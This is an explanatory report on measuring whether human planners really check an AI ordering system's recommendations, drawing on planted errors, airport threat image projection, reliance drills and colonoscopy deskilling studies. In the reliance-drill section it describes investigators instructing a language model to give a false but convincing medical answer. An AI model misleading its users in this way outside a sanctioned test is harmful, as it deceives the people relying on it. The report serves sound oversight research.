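A planner may sincerely give a reason that isn't what led to the decision. A planner who has already decided to accept an order and must then give a reason will look for something plausible to write, and may come to believe it. People don't always know what influenced them, as with the clinicians who denied that AI had misled them. A written reason is better evidence of what led to the decision if the planner entered it before seeing the recommendation.

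One test of a planner's stated reason is whether the same words would fit other orders, as "in line with demand" would fit thousands. A reason such as "The shops sold 112 cases last week, and the current price list gives 24 tins a case" fits very few, and a reviewer can verify it. At least one of the facts should come from a source that the approval screen doesn't display, because otherwise the planner can copy them all from the screen without checking anything.

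This standard will exclude some good judgement. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership but begins to doubt this because an algorithm scored the candidate 9. The score is easier to defend than an impression from an interview. The problem is probably smaller for stock orders, where most good reasons for a change involve a fact that somebody can look up.

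AI assistants make written reasons much less informative. A planner can ask an assistant to justify ordering 1,200 cases of tomatoes and get a fluent paragraph about seasonal demand, but the assistant could justify 120 cases just as fluently. Such text shows almost nothing about what the planner thought, and a reviewer often can't tell whether the planner or the assistant wrote it.

Asking for a few facts with their sources, instead of a paragraph, helps somewhat. The company should also log which records the assistant opened. If the assistant consulted the current price list, the order got an automated check, which the reviewer shouldn't credit to the planner. If the assistant took the pack size from the ordering software, even that automated check is worth very little.

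### Asking the planner

A reviewer can ask the planner about a sampled order, preferably the same day, since someone who handles 40 orders a day will soon forget most of them. "What quantity would have been too high?" and "What would you have ordered if the pack size had doubled?" are better questions than "Why did you accept this?", which invites a justification, because the planner has to know how the order works to answer them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests asking staff similar questions in training, such as how the algorithm's output would change if certain inputs changed.

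A good answer shows that the planner *can* reason about the order, but not that they did so at the time, because an experienced planner may approve an order unread and work out the answer when asked. A poor answer doesn't prove that the planner failed to reason, because they may have forgotten or be nervous. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm openly. Reviewers should therefore ask about both changed and accepted orders, or planners may decide to accept everything to avoid questions.

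### Deciding the case again

In a blind re-decision, someone decides a sampled case without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. For the tomatoes, the company would give a second planner the sales history, the stock count and the supplier's price list, and ask how many cases to order. If the second planner says about 120 and the first approved 1,200, something has clearly gone wrong.

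The second planner needs the evidence as it stood on the day of the original decision. If the file includes later sales, the right quantity will look more obvious than it was. The company therefore has to save the evidence for each order at the time of the decision, or at least be able to reconstruct it.

A patient's appeal at Cigna shows why the second decision needs to be independent. According to ProPublica, the company refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on the grounds that the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside doctor then reviewed his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. This is only one case, and the outside review wasn't necessarily blind. Appeals are also a poor way to estimate an error rate, because few people make them. Cigna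 expected appeals from only 5% of the people it refused in this way.

Even a properly blind second opinion can be wrong. Suppose a reviewer takes 100 orders that planners accepted from the second-look queue, about five of which are wrong. If the second planner judges 90% of all orders correctly, they will disagree with about 14 of the 100. Only four or five of those will be errors by the first planner, and the rest will be errors by the second. A third person should settle the disagreements and should see the first planner's reasons, because the first planner may have known something that wasn't in the file, such as a strike.

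Agreement between the planners doesn't show whether the first one thought about the decision. If both order 40 cases of soup, the company learns only that 40 was probably right.

### What chart reviews of drug alerts can show

Hospitals face the same problem when they audit overridden drug alerts. A pharmacist or doctor reviews the patient's chart and judges whether the override was appropriate. At the teaching hospital described earlier, where prescribers overrode nearly nine in ten of the most severe alerts, pharmacists thought only about 3% of the overrides needed a change.

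This is good evidence that most of the overrides did no harm, but it doesn't show that the prescribers read the alerts. An audit would also have to cover the alerts they accepted. If about 3% of those also needed a change, the prescribers were choosing no better than chance, but if half did, they were picking out the alerts that mattered. Even then, a prescriber who dismissed every alert unread would have been right about 91% of the time.

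Charts are also incomplete. A doctor may have discussed the risk with the patient without writing it down, so a careful override looks careless. Another may have clicked past an alert without considering it, when the patient's test results happened to make it irrelevant, and the chart will then appear to justify the override.

### A scoring sheet with two grades

Since a good decision can have a poor process behind it, and the reverse, the distributor should grade the two separately.

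| Grade | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Was the recommendation right, on the evidence available that day? | Yes, no, can't tell |
| Outcome | Was the final quantity right? | Yes; no, with a small loss; no, with a large loss |
| Process | Did the planner open the records that the plan lists? | All, some, none |
| Process | Does the reason contain a fact specific to this order? | Yes and it is true, yes but it is false, no |
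| Process | Could the planner explain the order when asked? | Yes, no, not asked |

Different people should assign the two grades if possible, because a reviewer who knows that the warehouse has 1,080 surplus cases of tomatoes will find it hard to believe that the planner was careful. The sheet leaves out time per order because people can easily pad it, but a reviewer can use very short times to decide which planners to ask.

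The two grades together suggest where the problem lies.

| | Clear signs of checking | No sign of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | No finding | Finding: an error would probably have gone through |
| Bad outcome | Finding: the evidence was wrong or the check was too weak | Finding: nobody checked, and an error went through |

A correct order can still warrant a finding, because when the software got the order right, the outcome doesn't show whether the planner would have stopped a bad one. This may seem harsh, since Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and a correct order did no harm. But the company pays for the second look because some of the other orders in the queue are wrong.

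It also takes many orders to tell the two planners apart by outcomes. A planner who approves everything in the second-look queue still gets a good outcome on 89% of orders. A weekly sample of 20 therefore has about a one-in-three chance of containing no more than one bad outcome, the number a reviewer would expect from the attentive planner. Process evidence builds up faster because every order can provide some. If reviewers find a specific, true fact behind 80% of the attentive planner's orders and 10% of the other's, they should find such facts for about 16 of 20 sampled orders from the attentive planner and two of 20 from the other.

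The finding applies only to orders that the reaction plan sends for a second look, because nobody is supposed to examine individual orders on the follow-directly route. It is about the safeguard and is not yet a judgement of the planner. An experienced planner may recognise a sensible order at a glance and leave no trace of having thought about it, so the reviewer should ask the planner before concluding that nobody checked.

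The company should also test the sheet by comparing process grades with detection rates. If planners with high process grades catch no more errors than those with low ones, the sheet is measuring how well people fill in forms. If a planner catches most errors but records little of their reasoning, the company should probably change what it asks planners to record.

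## Planting errors to see whether they are caught

The company can tell whether a planner's checks work only when a recommendation is wrong, and a weekly sample of 20 orders from the second-look queue contains about two wrong recommendations. It can learn faster by adding planted errors, which are wrong recommendations or test items inserted on purpose to see whether the reviewer catches them. The company already knows the right answers, so nobody has to go back through old orders to work them out.

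Airports have long planted X-ray images of weapons to see whether screeners catch them, and factories do the same with faulty parts. Organisations have much less experience of testing people who check AI this way.

### Building a test order

Suppose the company wants to know whether the planner for tinned goods would catch another mistake like the one with the tomatoes. It takes a real recommendation that somebody has already checked, such as 90 cases of chickpeas, and reruns the software with an out-of-date pack size, which changes the recommendation to 360 cases. This is better than typing in a wrong number because the explanation and confidence score will match the quantity, as they would in a real mistake.

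A colleague who doesn't know what the fault is should then have plenty of time to look for it. If the colleague can't find it, a planner who misses it hasn't necessarily been careless. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs, used errors that were easy to define, such as a figure from the wrong quarter, another company's figure or two swapped digits. The correct figures were all in the companies' published accounts, but three company names contained a hidden formatting character, so the reviewer's attempts to look up those companies failed. A planner who can't open the right price list would fail a test for the same reason.

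The mix of planted errors also matters. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI review tools. The best tool caught 71 and the worst 30. Every tool missed the same seven errors, all of which were pieces of information Litvak had deleted rather than mistakes he had added. The distributor should therefore sometimes remove a recommendation to see whether anybody notices, while keeping the correct order ready in the background.

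The test order should carry the same kind of flag as a real order and join the planner's queue at an unpredictable time, because a planner who gets a test every Tuesday may be careful only on that day. In their plan for testing planted images at airports, *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, Cormier and Fobes (1996) expected a variable rate to work much better than a fixed one.

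The software then records what the planner does. The company has to decide beforehand what counts as catching the error. Rejecting the order or cutting it to about 90 cases should count, but trimming it from 360 to 340 should not.

Whatever the planner decides, the test order must not reach the supplier. It is safest to block it in the system that sends orders out, which should send the original order for 90 cases instead. The company also has to delete the false quantity from its records, in case the software later learns from it. As soon as the planner decides, they should receive a message explaining that the order was a test, along with the price list that exposes the fault.

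### What 11 planted errors can show

Suppose each planner gets 11 planted errors over four weeks, and the company raises an alarm if they catch three or fewer. For a planner with detection rate *d*, the chance of an alarm is:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{11}{k}d^k(1-d)^{11-k}$$

| Planner's true detection rate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 40% | 30% |
| 20% | 84% |
| 0% | 100% |

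A planner who catches 60% of errors rarely fails the test, but one who catches 20% usually does. A reviewer would have to examine about 165 randomly sampled orders per planner from the second-look queue to tell the two apart about as well. That would take 11 hours per planner, or 55 for the team. Building the team's 55 planted errors would take about 14 hours if each took 15 minutes.

If all five planners catch 60% of errors and the company runs 13 rounds a year, it should still expect about two false alarms a year. Testing the planner on a second set of 11 planted errors before anyone draws conclusions mostly solves this problem. The chance of two alarms in a row is about 0.1% for a planner who catches 60% of errors and 70% for one who catches 20%.

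Eleven tests are far too few to measure a planner's detection rate precisely. If a planner catches six, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%. But if the five planners together catch 33 of 55, their average detection rate is probably between 47% and 73%. With the costs used earlier, that puts the threshold for a second look between 1.6% and 2.5%, which is precise enough to be useful.

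Planted errors can't replace the review sample, because they don't show how often the software is wrong or in what ways. They also don't measure the false override rate, since a planner who rejects every order in the queue would catch all 11 planted errors. The company should mix in some correct orders that look odd, such as a large one for a real promotion, and count how many the planner wrongly overrides.

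### Threat image projection at airports

Airport security officers search X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs, which almost no bags contain. Threat image projection adds an X-ray image of a threat to the image of a passenger's bag. An officer who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was an added image. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without the added image. If it wasn't, colleagues search the bag.

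The European Commission's 2015 aviation security rules require the system to place threats in varied positions and give no sign that one is coming. It must display a message after a catch, a miss or a false alarm, and keep each officer's results for at least 12 months. An airport that uses the system for officers' regular training needs a library of at least 6,000 images showing 1,500 different threat articles.

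The best evidence on whether the scores are meaningful comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The system added a threat image to 2.9% of the bags.

They compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which the airport recruited people to try to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers caught 79% of these items, and those who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. In their model, an officer whose score on planted images was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% pass rate to about 85%. This study is valuable because it is much larger than an earlier one, which found such a link in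 one set of data but not in another.

Officers caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so the scores are better for comparing officers, or tracking one team over time, than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

Planting threats also makes them less rare, which should reduce officers' tendency to miss rare things, and the messages give officers feedback that they would otherwise almost never get. But Buser and colleagues didn't compare officers with and without planted images, so their results support the method more as a way to measure performance than as a way to improve it. The distributor would gain little from making errors less rare, because eleven extra errors among about 840 orders would raise the share that are wrong only from 11.4% to 12.6%.

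The machines in this study also lacked automatic explosive detection, so the officers were searching for threats themselves rather than deciding whether to accept a software recommendation. Airports are now adding software that detects prohibited items, and the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) is drafting a paper on how planted images should work with it.

### Why ranking people takes more tests

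With 11 tests, it is easy to tell a planner who catches 20% of errors from one who catches 60%, because the gap is large compared with the effect of chance. Most differences between colleagues are much smaller. If one planner catches 70% of errors and another 60%, the worse one will score higher on 11 tests nearly a quarter of the time. Telling them apart to the same standard as in the sampling calculations takes about 280 planted errors for each planner.

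Psychologists describe this problem with a measure called reliability, which is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

A reliability of 0.7 means that 30% of the variation is noise. Buser and colleagues consider this enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. If a test has reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of one *k* times as long:

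$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

The airport's data fitted this formula well. About 100 planted images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7 when the images were hard enough that officers caught fewer than 90% of them. By the formula, raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many images.

| Reliability | Images needed, first half-year | Images needed, last half-year | Officers with too few images, last half-year |
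|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 100% |

This many images are needed because the officers caught planted images at fairly similar rates. If officers catch 85% of planted images on average, luck typically moves a score based on 100 images by about 3.6 points. A reliability of 0.7 then implies that officers' true rates typically differ from the average by only five or six points. Over the four years, average scores rose and officers became even harder to tell apart. They may have improved or become familiar with the images.

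This matters because airports act on the scores. Under EU rules, officers who score below a set minimum must have extra training, and at many airports they can't screen bags again until they pass an image test. The U.S. Code similarly requires remedial training for officers who fail an operational test. Setting a minimum score is fairer than ranking officers, because those far below the minimum will stand out even in a modest sample. But an officer just below it may only have been unlucky.

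A planner who receives 11 planted errors every four weeks would take more than eight months to reach 100. The distributor should therefore use the results to find serious lapses, not to rank planners or set their bonuses.

### When planted items look fake

If people can recognise the planted items, the test measures how well they do so rather than how well they catch real errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 airport officers to rate 600 planted images. The officers judged that 24% contained a visible artefact, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of the images.

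The problems were concentrated in images where the system added the threat to loose items in a tray. Of these images, 65% had an artefact or an unrealistic scenario, compared with 8% of those where it added the threat to a bag. An airport could therefore avoid many of the problems by adding threats to bags more often. Riz à Porta and colleagues would still keep some threats in trays, because officers might otherwise stop paying attention to trays.

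Another solution is to prepare whole images of bags with threats inside, so that somebody can reject the unconvincing ones in advance. This works only where officers can't see the actual bags. Using whole images also lets an airport insert harmless bags and measure false alarms, which the system in Buser and colleagues' study couldn't do. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend a large library of threats that represent what officers have to find.

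The distributor's planners would soon notice if every test order were exactly ten times too big. They might also warn each other to check the chickpea order. The company should copy the size and type of real past errors, use different products for each planner and retire each test after one use.

The company can also check whether the planted errors are too easy to spot. With 20 orders sampled from each planner's queue every week, four weeks of reviews will include about 46 orders where the software was really wrong. If the planners caught 50 of the 55 planted errors but only 25 of the 46 real ones, the planted errors are probably too easy, and the company should trust the lower figure.

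### Red rabbits and covert tests

In factories, planted errors usually test machines. A "red rabbit" is a part with a known defect that staff run through an inspection machine to see whether it rejects the part. *What is a Red Rabbit in Manufacturing?* gives the example of a brake disc with a hole drilled in the wrong place. According to EASE (2024), a software company, a device meant to prevent errors gives a false sense of security if nobody checks that it works. Martensen notes that the car industry's 2024 guidance on control plans lists red rabbits among the tools suppliers are expected to use.

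The distributor's red rabbit is a test order that should set off one of its automatic triggers. If the order goes down the follow-directly route instead, more care by the planners would not have helped. The test takes none of the planners' time, so the distributor can run it every morning.

Covert tests cover more of the system than either a red rabbit or a planted image. At an airport, they can show whether officers notice a suspicious bag on the screen and also whether they search it properly by hand. Buser and colleagues argue that planted images can't replace covert tests, partly because officers who see only planted threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted image.

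For the distributor, a covert test might begin with an out-of-date price file for a product that exists only in the database. The supply manager could see whether the trigger fires, whether the planner finds the fault, and whether anybody reports it. Reporting matters because if the planner only corrects the quantity, the company won't know to fix the file and the next order will go wrong too.

### Reliance drills

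In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose planting errors to test people who work with AI. They define over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. In a reliance drill, an organisation deliberately makes an AI system worse to see whether the user over-relies on it. They compare these drills to the fake scam emails that many companies send their staff.

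Investigators can plant errors by editing the AI's answers by hand or by instructing the AI to mislead the user. In one example, investigators told a language model to give a false but convincing answer to a medical question. The model attributed a heart sound to the wrong condition and gave a plausible explanation. Without the instruction, it usually answered the question correctly.

A drill has five steps. The organisation first chooses a kind of mistake to introduce that is significant but not too obvious. It then assesses the risks, runs the drill, checks for unintended harm and corrects any over-reliance, starting with a simple warning. In a hypothetical medical example, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a planted medical mistake. The email system stops the doctor from sending anything during the drill, and doctors can suspend drills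 if a patient needs an urgent reply.

Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills where the risk is always too high. Their main example is nuclear command and control, where it would be extremely dangerous for an AI system ever to mislead its user. They also rule out live drills for military staff who use AI to detect threats. In these settings, drills should happen only in a separate training environment. They advise caution wherever decisions are urgent, open-ended or irreversible, or where there are few other safeguards.

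The proposed pass mark is too strict, because anyone who misses even one planted mistake counts as potentially over-reliant. A planner who catches 95% of mistakes would still miss at least one of 11 planted ones about 43% of the time. The proposed rate of planting is also too low to learn much about one person. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day would see a planted mistake about once every 20 working days, so seeing 11 would take most of a year.

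A missed mistake also doesn't prove over-reliance under their definition, because the person might have got the problem wrong alone. The organisation therefore needs to measure how well people do unaided. Hunter and colleagues outline a randomised trial that would include this measure. At least 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. The trial would test whether drills reduce over-reliance and whether they make people too suspicious of good advice.

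Nobody seems to have published results from that trial or from a reliance drill in a workplace, although companies may have run drills privately. The idea is plausible but untested in the setting it was designed for.

### Experts who noticed the error and left their rating alone

The closest published test is an experiment on rating teaching videos, reported in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, July 2026). Twelve experts watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. Dong and colleagues had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

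The experts caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors, meaning they clearly disagreed with the altered score. They also disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct scores. Larger errors were easier to catch.

| Size of planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

A company can therefore get almost any detection rate by choosing how large to make the errors, which is another reason to copy real ones. Reviewers can also do better at catching real errors. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court judgments against defendants who hadn't responded caught most of the AI's own mistakes.

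The experts in the video study often recognised an error without changing their rating. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues suggest treating an expert's disagreement as a sign that a case needs further review, even if the rating stays the same.

Leaving the rating alone was often the right response, though. The experts had given their own scores before they saw the AI's, so a wrong AI score did no damage unless they moved towards it. They did this in only 17% of their revisions on the planted errors, or about 11 of 312 ratings. This is some evidence for asking people to decide first, although the study had no group that saw the AI's scores from the start.

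The same behaviour would be a failure on an ordinary approval screen. A planner who thinks 360 cases of chickpeas looks high but clicks "Approve" has noticed the error and still placed the order. The company should record doubts separately from final quantities, because missing an error and approving it despite doubts need different remedies. A planner who never noticed may need more time or better evidence. One who noticed but approved the order may find changing it too much trouble, or may worry about being blamed for changing it.

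The study is small, and the experts' scores often differed, so some "errors" were partly matters of opinion. Dong and colleagues removed eight planted errors because the experts had no clear consensus or because the videos alone didn't show enough to identify them. Most stock orders have a more definite right answer.

### Deception, accidents and trust

Planting errors means deceiving staff about particular orders, but the company can announce that tests will happen and keep only the timing secret. The airport officers knew that planted images were measuring their performance, and their scores still predicted the results of covert tests. The distributor couldn't keep the practice secret for long anyway, because the first message after a test would reveal it.

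Openness doesn't remove the strain of being tested. Hunter and colleagues warn that people may become anxious if they could be tricked at any moment, and that some may switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend watching the effect on morale and discussing each drill with the person afterwards. That discussion should also cover whether the test was fair, since a planner may have had a good reason for accepting the order.

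The most serious practical risk is that a planted error has real consequences. An airport can remove a false image without touching the bag, but a stock order may have effects outside the software. A planner might ring the supplier to ask for 360 cases, or ask the warehouse to clear space. The company should cancel any such arrangements as soon as the planner has decided, and avoid tests close to a supplier's cut-off. It should test the block on outgoing orders with a harmless quantity before relying on it. If it can't build a reliable block, it should use a copy of the system, and accept that planners will probably be more careful there than usual.

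Tests can also damage trust in the software. Some loss of trust may be useful if planners have been trusting it too much, but they may overreact and start changing good orders. At the earlier costs, each percentage point added to the false override rate in the second-look queue costs about €1,860 a week, while each point added to the detection rate saves €600. The tests would have to raise detection by more than three points to offset one extra point of false overrides. They therefore need to include the odd-looking but correct orders, and the message after each one should tell the planner that the software was right.

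## Withholding the recommendation to test unaided judgement

A planner who catches a planted error has checked the software's figure, but may not be able to choose a quantity without it. After two years of reviewing recommendations, a planner may easily notice that 1,200 cases of tomatoes is too many and still struggle to work out that 120 is enough. Someone who could set every order by hand may also approve the software's figures unread. To find out what planners can do unaided, the company has to withhold the recommendation and let them decide.

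### Three ways to withhold it

The software can hide its recommendation on a random sample of orders, such as 50 a week from the second-look queue. The planner sees the usual evidence and an empty box for the quantity. The screen also has to hide any trigger that reveals the recommended quantity, because a planner who reads "over three times average weekly sales" can work out roughly what the software proposed. The software still calculates and stores a quantity, so the company can later compare it with the planner's.

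Alternatively, the company can switch the software off for one product group for a morning. This tests more of the job, because planners have to notice which products need an order, and it shows how much work they can get through. At four minutes an order, a planner can set about 120 orders in an eight-hour day, less than a third of their share of 400. The company should choose the mornings at random, since planners will look better unaided if it always picks quiet ones.

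In a simulator session, planners work on past or invented orders in a copy of the system. The company can show the recommendation to some planners and withhold it from others working on the same orders. It can also include rare situations, such as a supplier's strike during an outage. But planners know their decisions won't lead to real deliveries, so they may take more or less care than usual.

The company can make several comparisons with the results, and they estimate different things.

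| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Orders with and without the recommendation, chosen at random in the same weeks | What the software adds to planners' decisions now |
| Unaided orders now and before the software arrived | The change in unaided judgement, plus the effect of anything else that changed |
| Orders with the recommendation now and unaided orders before | The overall effect of introducing the software, plus the effect of anything else that changed |
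| Planners alone and software alone on the same orders | Which of them does better |
| Simulator scores now and in earlier sessions | The change in unaided skill under test conditions |

The gap between aided and unaided orders shows what the software adds now, which may differ from the benefit of having introduced it. If planners have become worse on their own, the gap will grow even though the software is no better. Companies can detect this only by comparing today's unaided orders with a record from before the software arrived, and many won't have one.

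### Ten minutes of manual control

Taking automation away for a while may also make people check it better when it returns. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation much like the one in the 1993 complacency study, with an automated routine monitoring the engines. One group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been missing too many failures took over. For the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

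All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that had a manual period detected significantly more after it.

This evidence is about checking, not unaided skill. The experiment also followed people for only 40 minutes after the manual period, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts until the next day. If it does, an unaided morning would improve planners' attention as well as test their judgement. The company could save money by copying the second group and giving extra unaided mornings only to planners who miss many planted errors.

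### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that people get worse without their software comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals judge them partly by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, they used the AI on some days and not on others.

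| Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|
| About three months before AI (795) | 28.4% |
| About three months after, AI off (648) | 22.4% |
| About three months after, AI on (734) | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The table also shows that the AI seemed to add 2.9 points in the later period, but detection with the AI was still 3.1 points lower than before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI because doctors in the unaided group may already have got worse.

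Something else may have reduced detection in both groups. In January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many examinations in the later period. The later patients were slightly younger, but the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't tell whether doctors were rushing. The fall was largest at the two centres with the highest starting rates, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck. Doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

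Even if AI did cause the fall, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have looked less carefully, which would be easier to reverse.

Later research has not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

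| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. But the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, so it doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The study lasted about two years, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss among the less experienced doctors.

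*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Over three years, detection in the other rooms did not decline. This study wasn't randomised either, and doctors may have been improving anyway.

The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI has gone. For the distributor, the Polish study is more like the first day of an outage, and the Norwegian one more like an outage that lasts for months. Hiding a few recommendations among hundreds of visible ones would measure how planners perform on the first day, but measuring how they perform in a long outage would require a longer period without the software. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues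 similarly say in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, a position statement for Europe's endoscopy society, that a "washout period" may be needed to see what doctors can do unaided.

### How airlines keep pilots in practice

Airlines have dealt with this problem for much longer. Pilots usually fly by hand only during takeoff and landing, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Its guidance for airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022), treats the loss of manual skills as a potential safety weakness and tells airlines to encourage practice on ordinary flights. It says pilots should occasionally fly a whole departure and arrival by hand, and possibly the whole flight.

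The captain decides when to fly manually, after considering the weather, traffic, time of day, the crew's experience and the condition of the aircraft. The FAA advises against blanket rules such as "never at night". It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. It gave much the same advice in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), which suggests that nobody has established how much practice is enough.

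Letting the captain choose when to fly by hand is sensible for practice but would be a poor way to measure skill. If pilots fly by hand mainly in good weather, their results will look better than they would in an emergency. The distributor could let planners choose when to practise, but it should randomly select the orders used to measure their skill.

Pilots should practise some manoeuvres only in a simulator, and the FAA warns that familiar exercises may not reveal a pilot's true skill. It recommends adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. Accident and incident reports also link manual flying errors in abnormal situations to weak cognitive skills, so pilots need to practise more than moving the controls. Tests for planners should likewise assess how well they work out a quantity rather than whether they can enter it.

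### What withholding good advice costs

Suppose planners get 5% of the orders in the second-look queue wrong with the software and would get 15% wrong without it. Hiding 50 recommendations a week would then cause five extra wrong orders, which cost €2,500 at €500 each.

By the standards of the earlier sampling calculations, the company would need about 110 orders of each kind to detect that gap, which would take a little over two weeks for the whole team. But to detect a decline, such as a rise in planners' unaided error rate from 15% to 20%, it would need about 710 hidden orders in each of two periods. Each period would take 14 weeks, and the extra mistakes in the first alone would cost about €35,500.

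Testing planners on past orders is much cheaper. Working through 710 of them would take 47 hours, or about €2,800 of planners' time, and nobody would receive the wrong goods. This is probably the best way to track skill over the years, with a small number of real orders added to check that planners do about as well when the result matters.

The company can limit the harm on those real orders by choosing ones that are small, returnable and well ahead of the supplier's cut-off. The results then apply only to orders of that kind, so a planner who can restock paper bags unaided may still need the recommendation to order fresh fish.

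The company can also use a decide-first screen, which reveals the recommendation in time for the planner to correct the order. If this corrected four of the five extra mistakes, the weekly cost would fall to €500. But people may try less hard when they know that help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A planner's first answers may therefore understate what they could do in a real outage. The company could check for this by leaving out the reveal on a few low-stakes orders.

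In medicine, any harm from withholding the AI's recommendation falls on patients, who gain little from the doctor practising without it. The Polish researchers considered it ethical to examine patients without AI because both methods were part of routine care. This argument is reasonable while the evidence on how much the AI helps remains mixed. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without. But Mori and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of non-randomised studies from ordinary practice that found no improvement.

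The argument would weaken if AI prevents cancers. HMP Global Learning Network reports on an American comparison in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. If AI caused the whole difference, which this kind of comparison can't establish, withholding it from 1,000 patients would lead to about one more cancer. It would then be hard to justify withholding AI from real patients just to keep doctors in practice, and using recorded examinations would be better.

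### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Some loss of skill may be harmless. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and focus more on other parts of the job. A doctor who relies on AI to spot growths might put more effort into getting a clear view of the whole bowel. They compare this to using calculators and autopilot, and argue that it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need if the automation is missing, degraded or misleading.

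This claim is narrower than it first appears, because van de Sande and colleagues also recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. There is little direct evidence that practising with the AI off works. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

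The distributor could let a skill go only if the software failed rarely and noticeably, and if a backup could work without that skill for as long as an outage might last. The backup would also have to be unaffected by whatever broke the software. Repeating the last accepted quantities would probably get the company through two days without forecasts, but a second forecasting program that reads the same corrupted price file would fail along with the first.

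The hardest condition to meet is that the company no longer relies on the person to catch the software's errors. A planner needs some idea of a sensible quantity to see that an order for 1,200 cases is absurd, so a planner who loses the ability to set orders may also become worse at checking them. An airline can't meet this condition because it relies on its pilots to take over when the automation fails.

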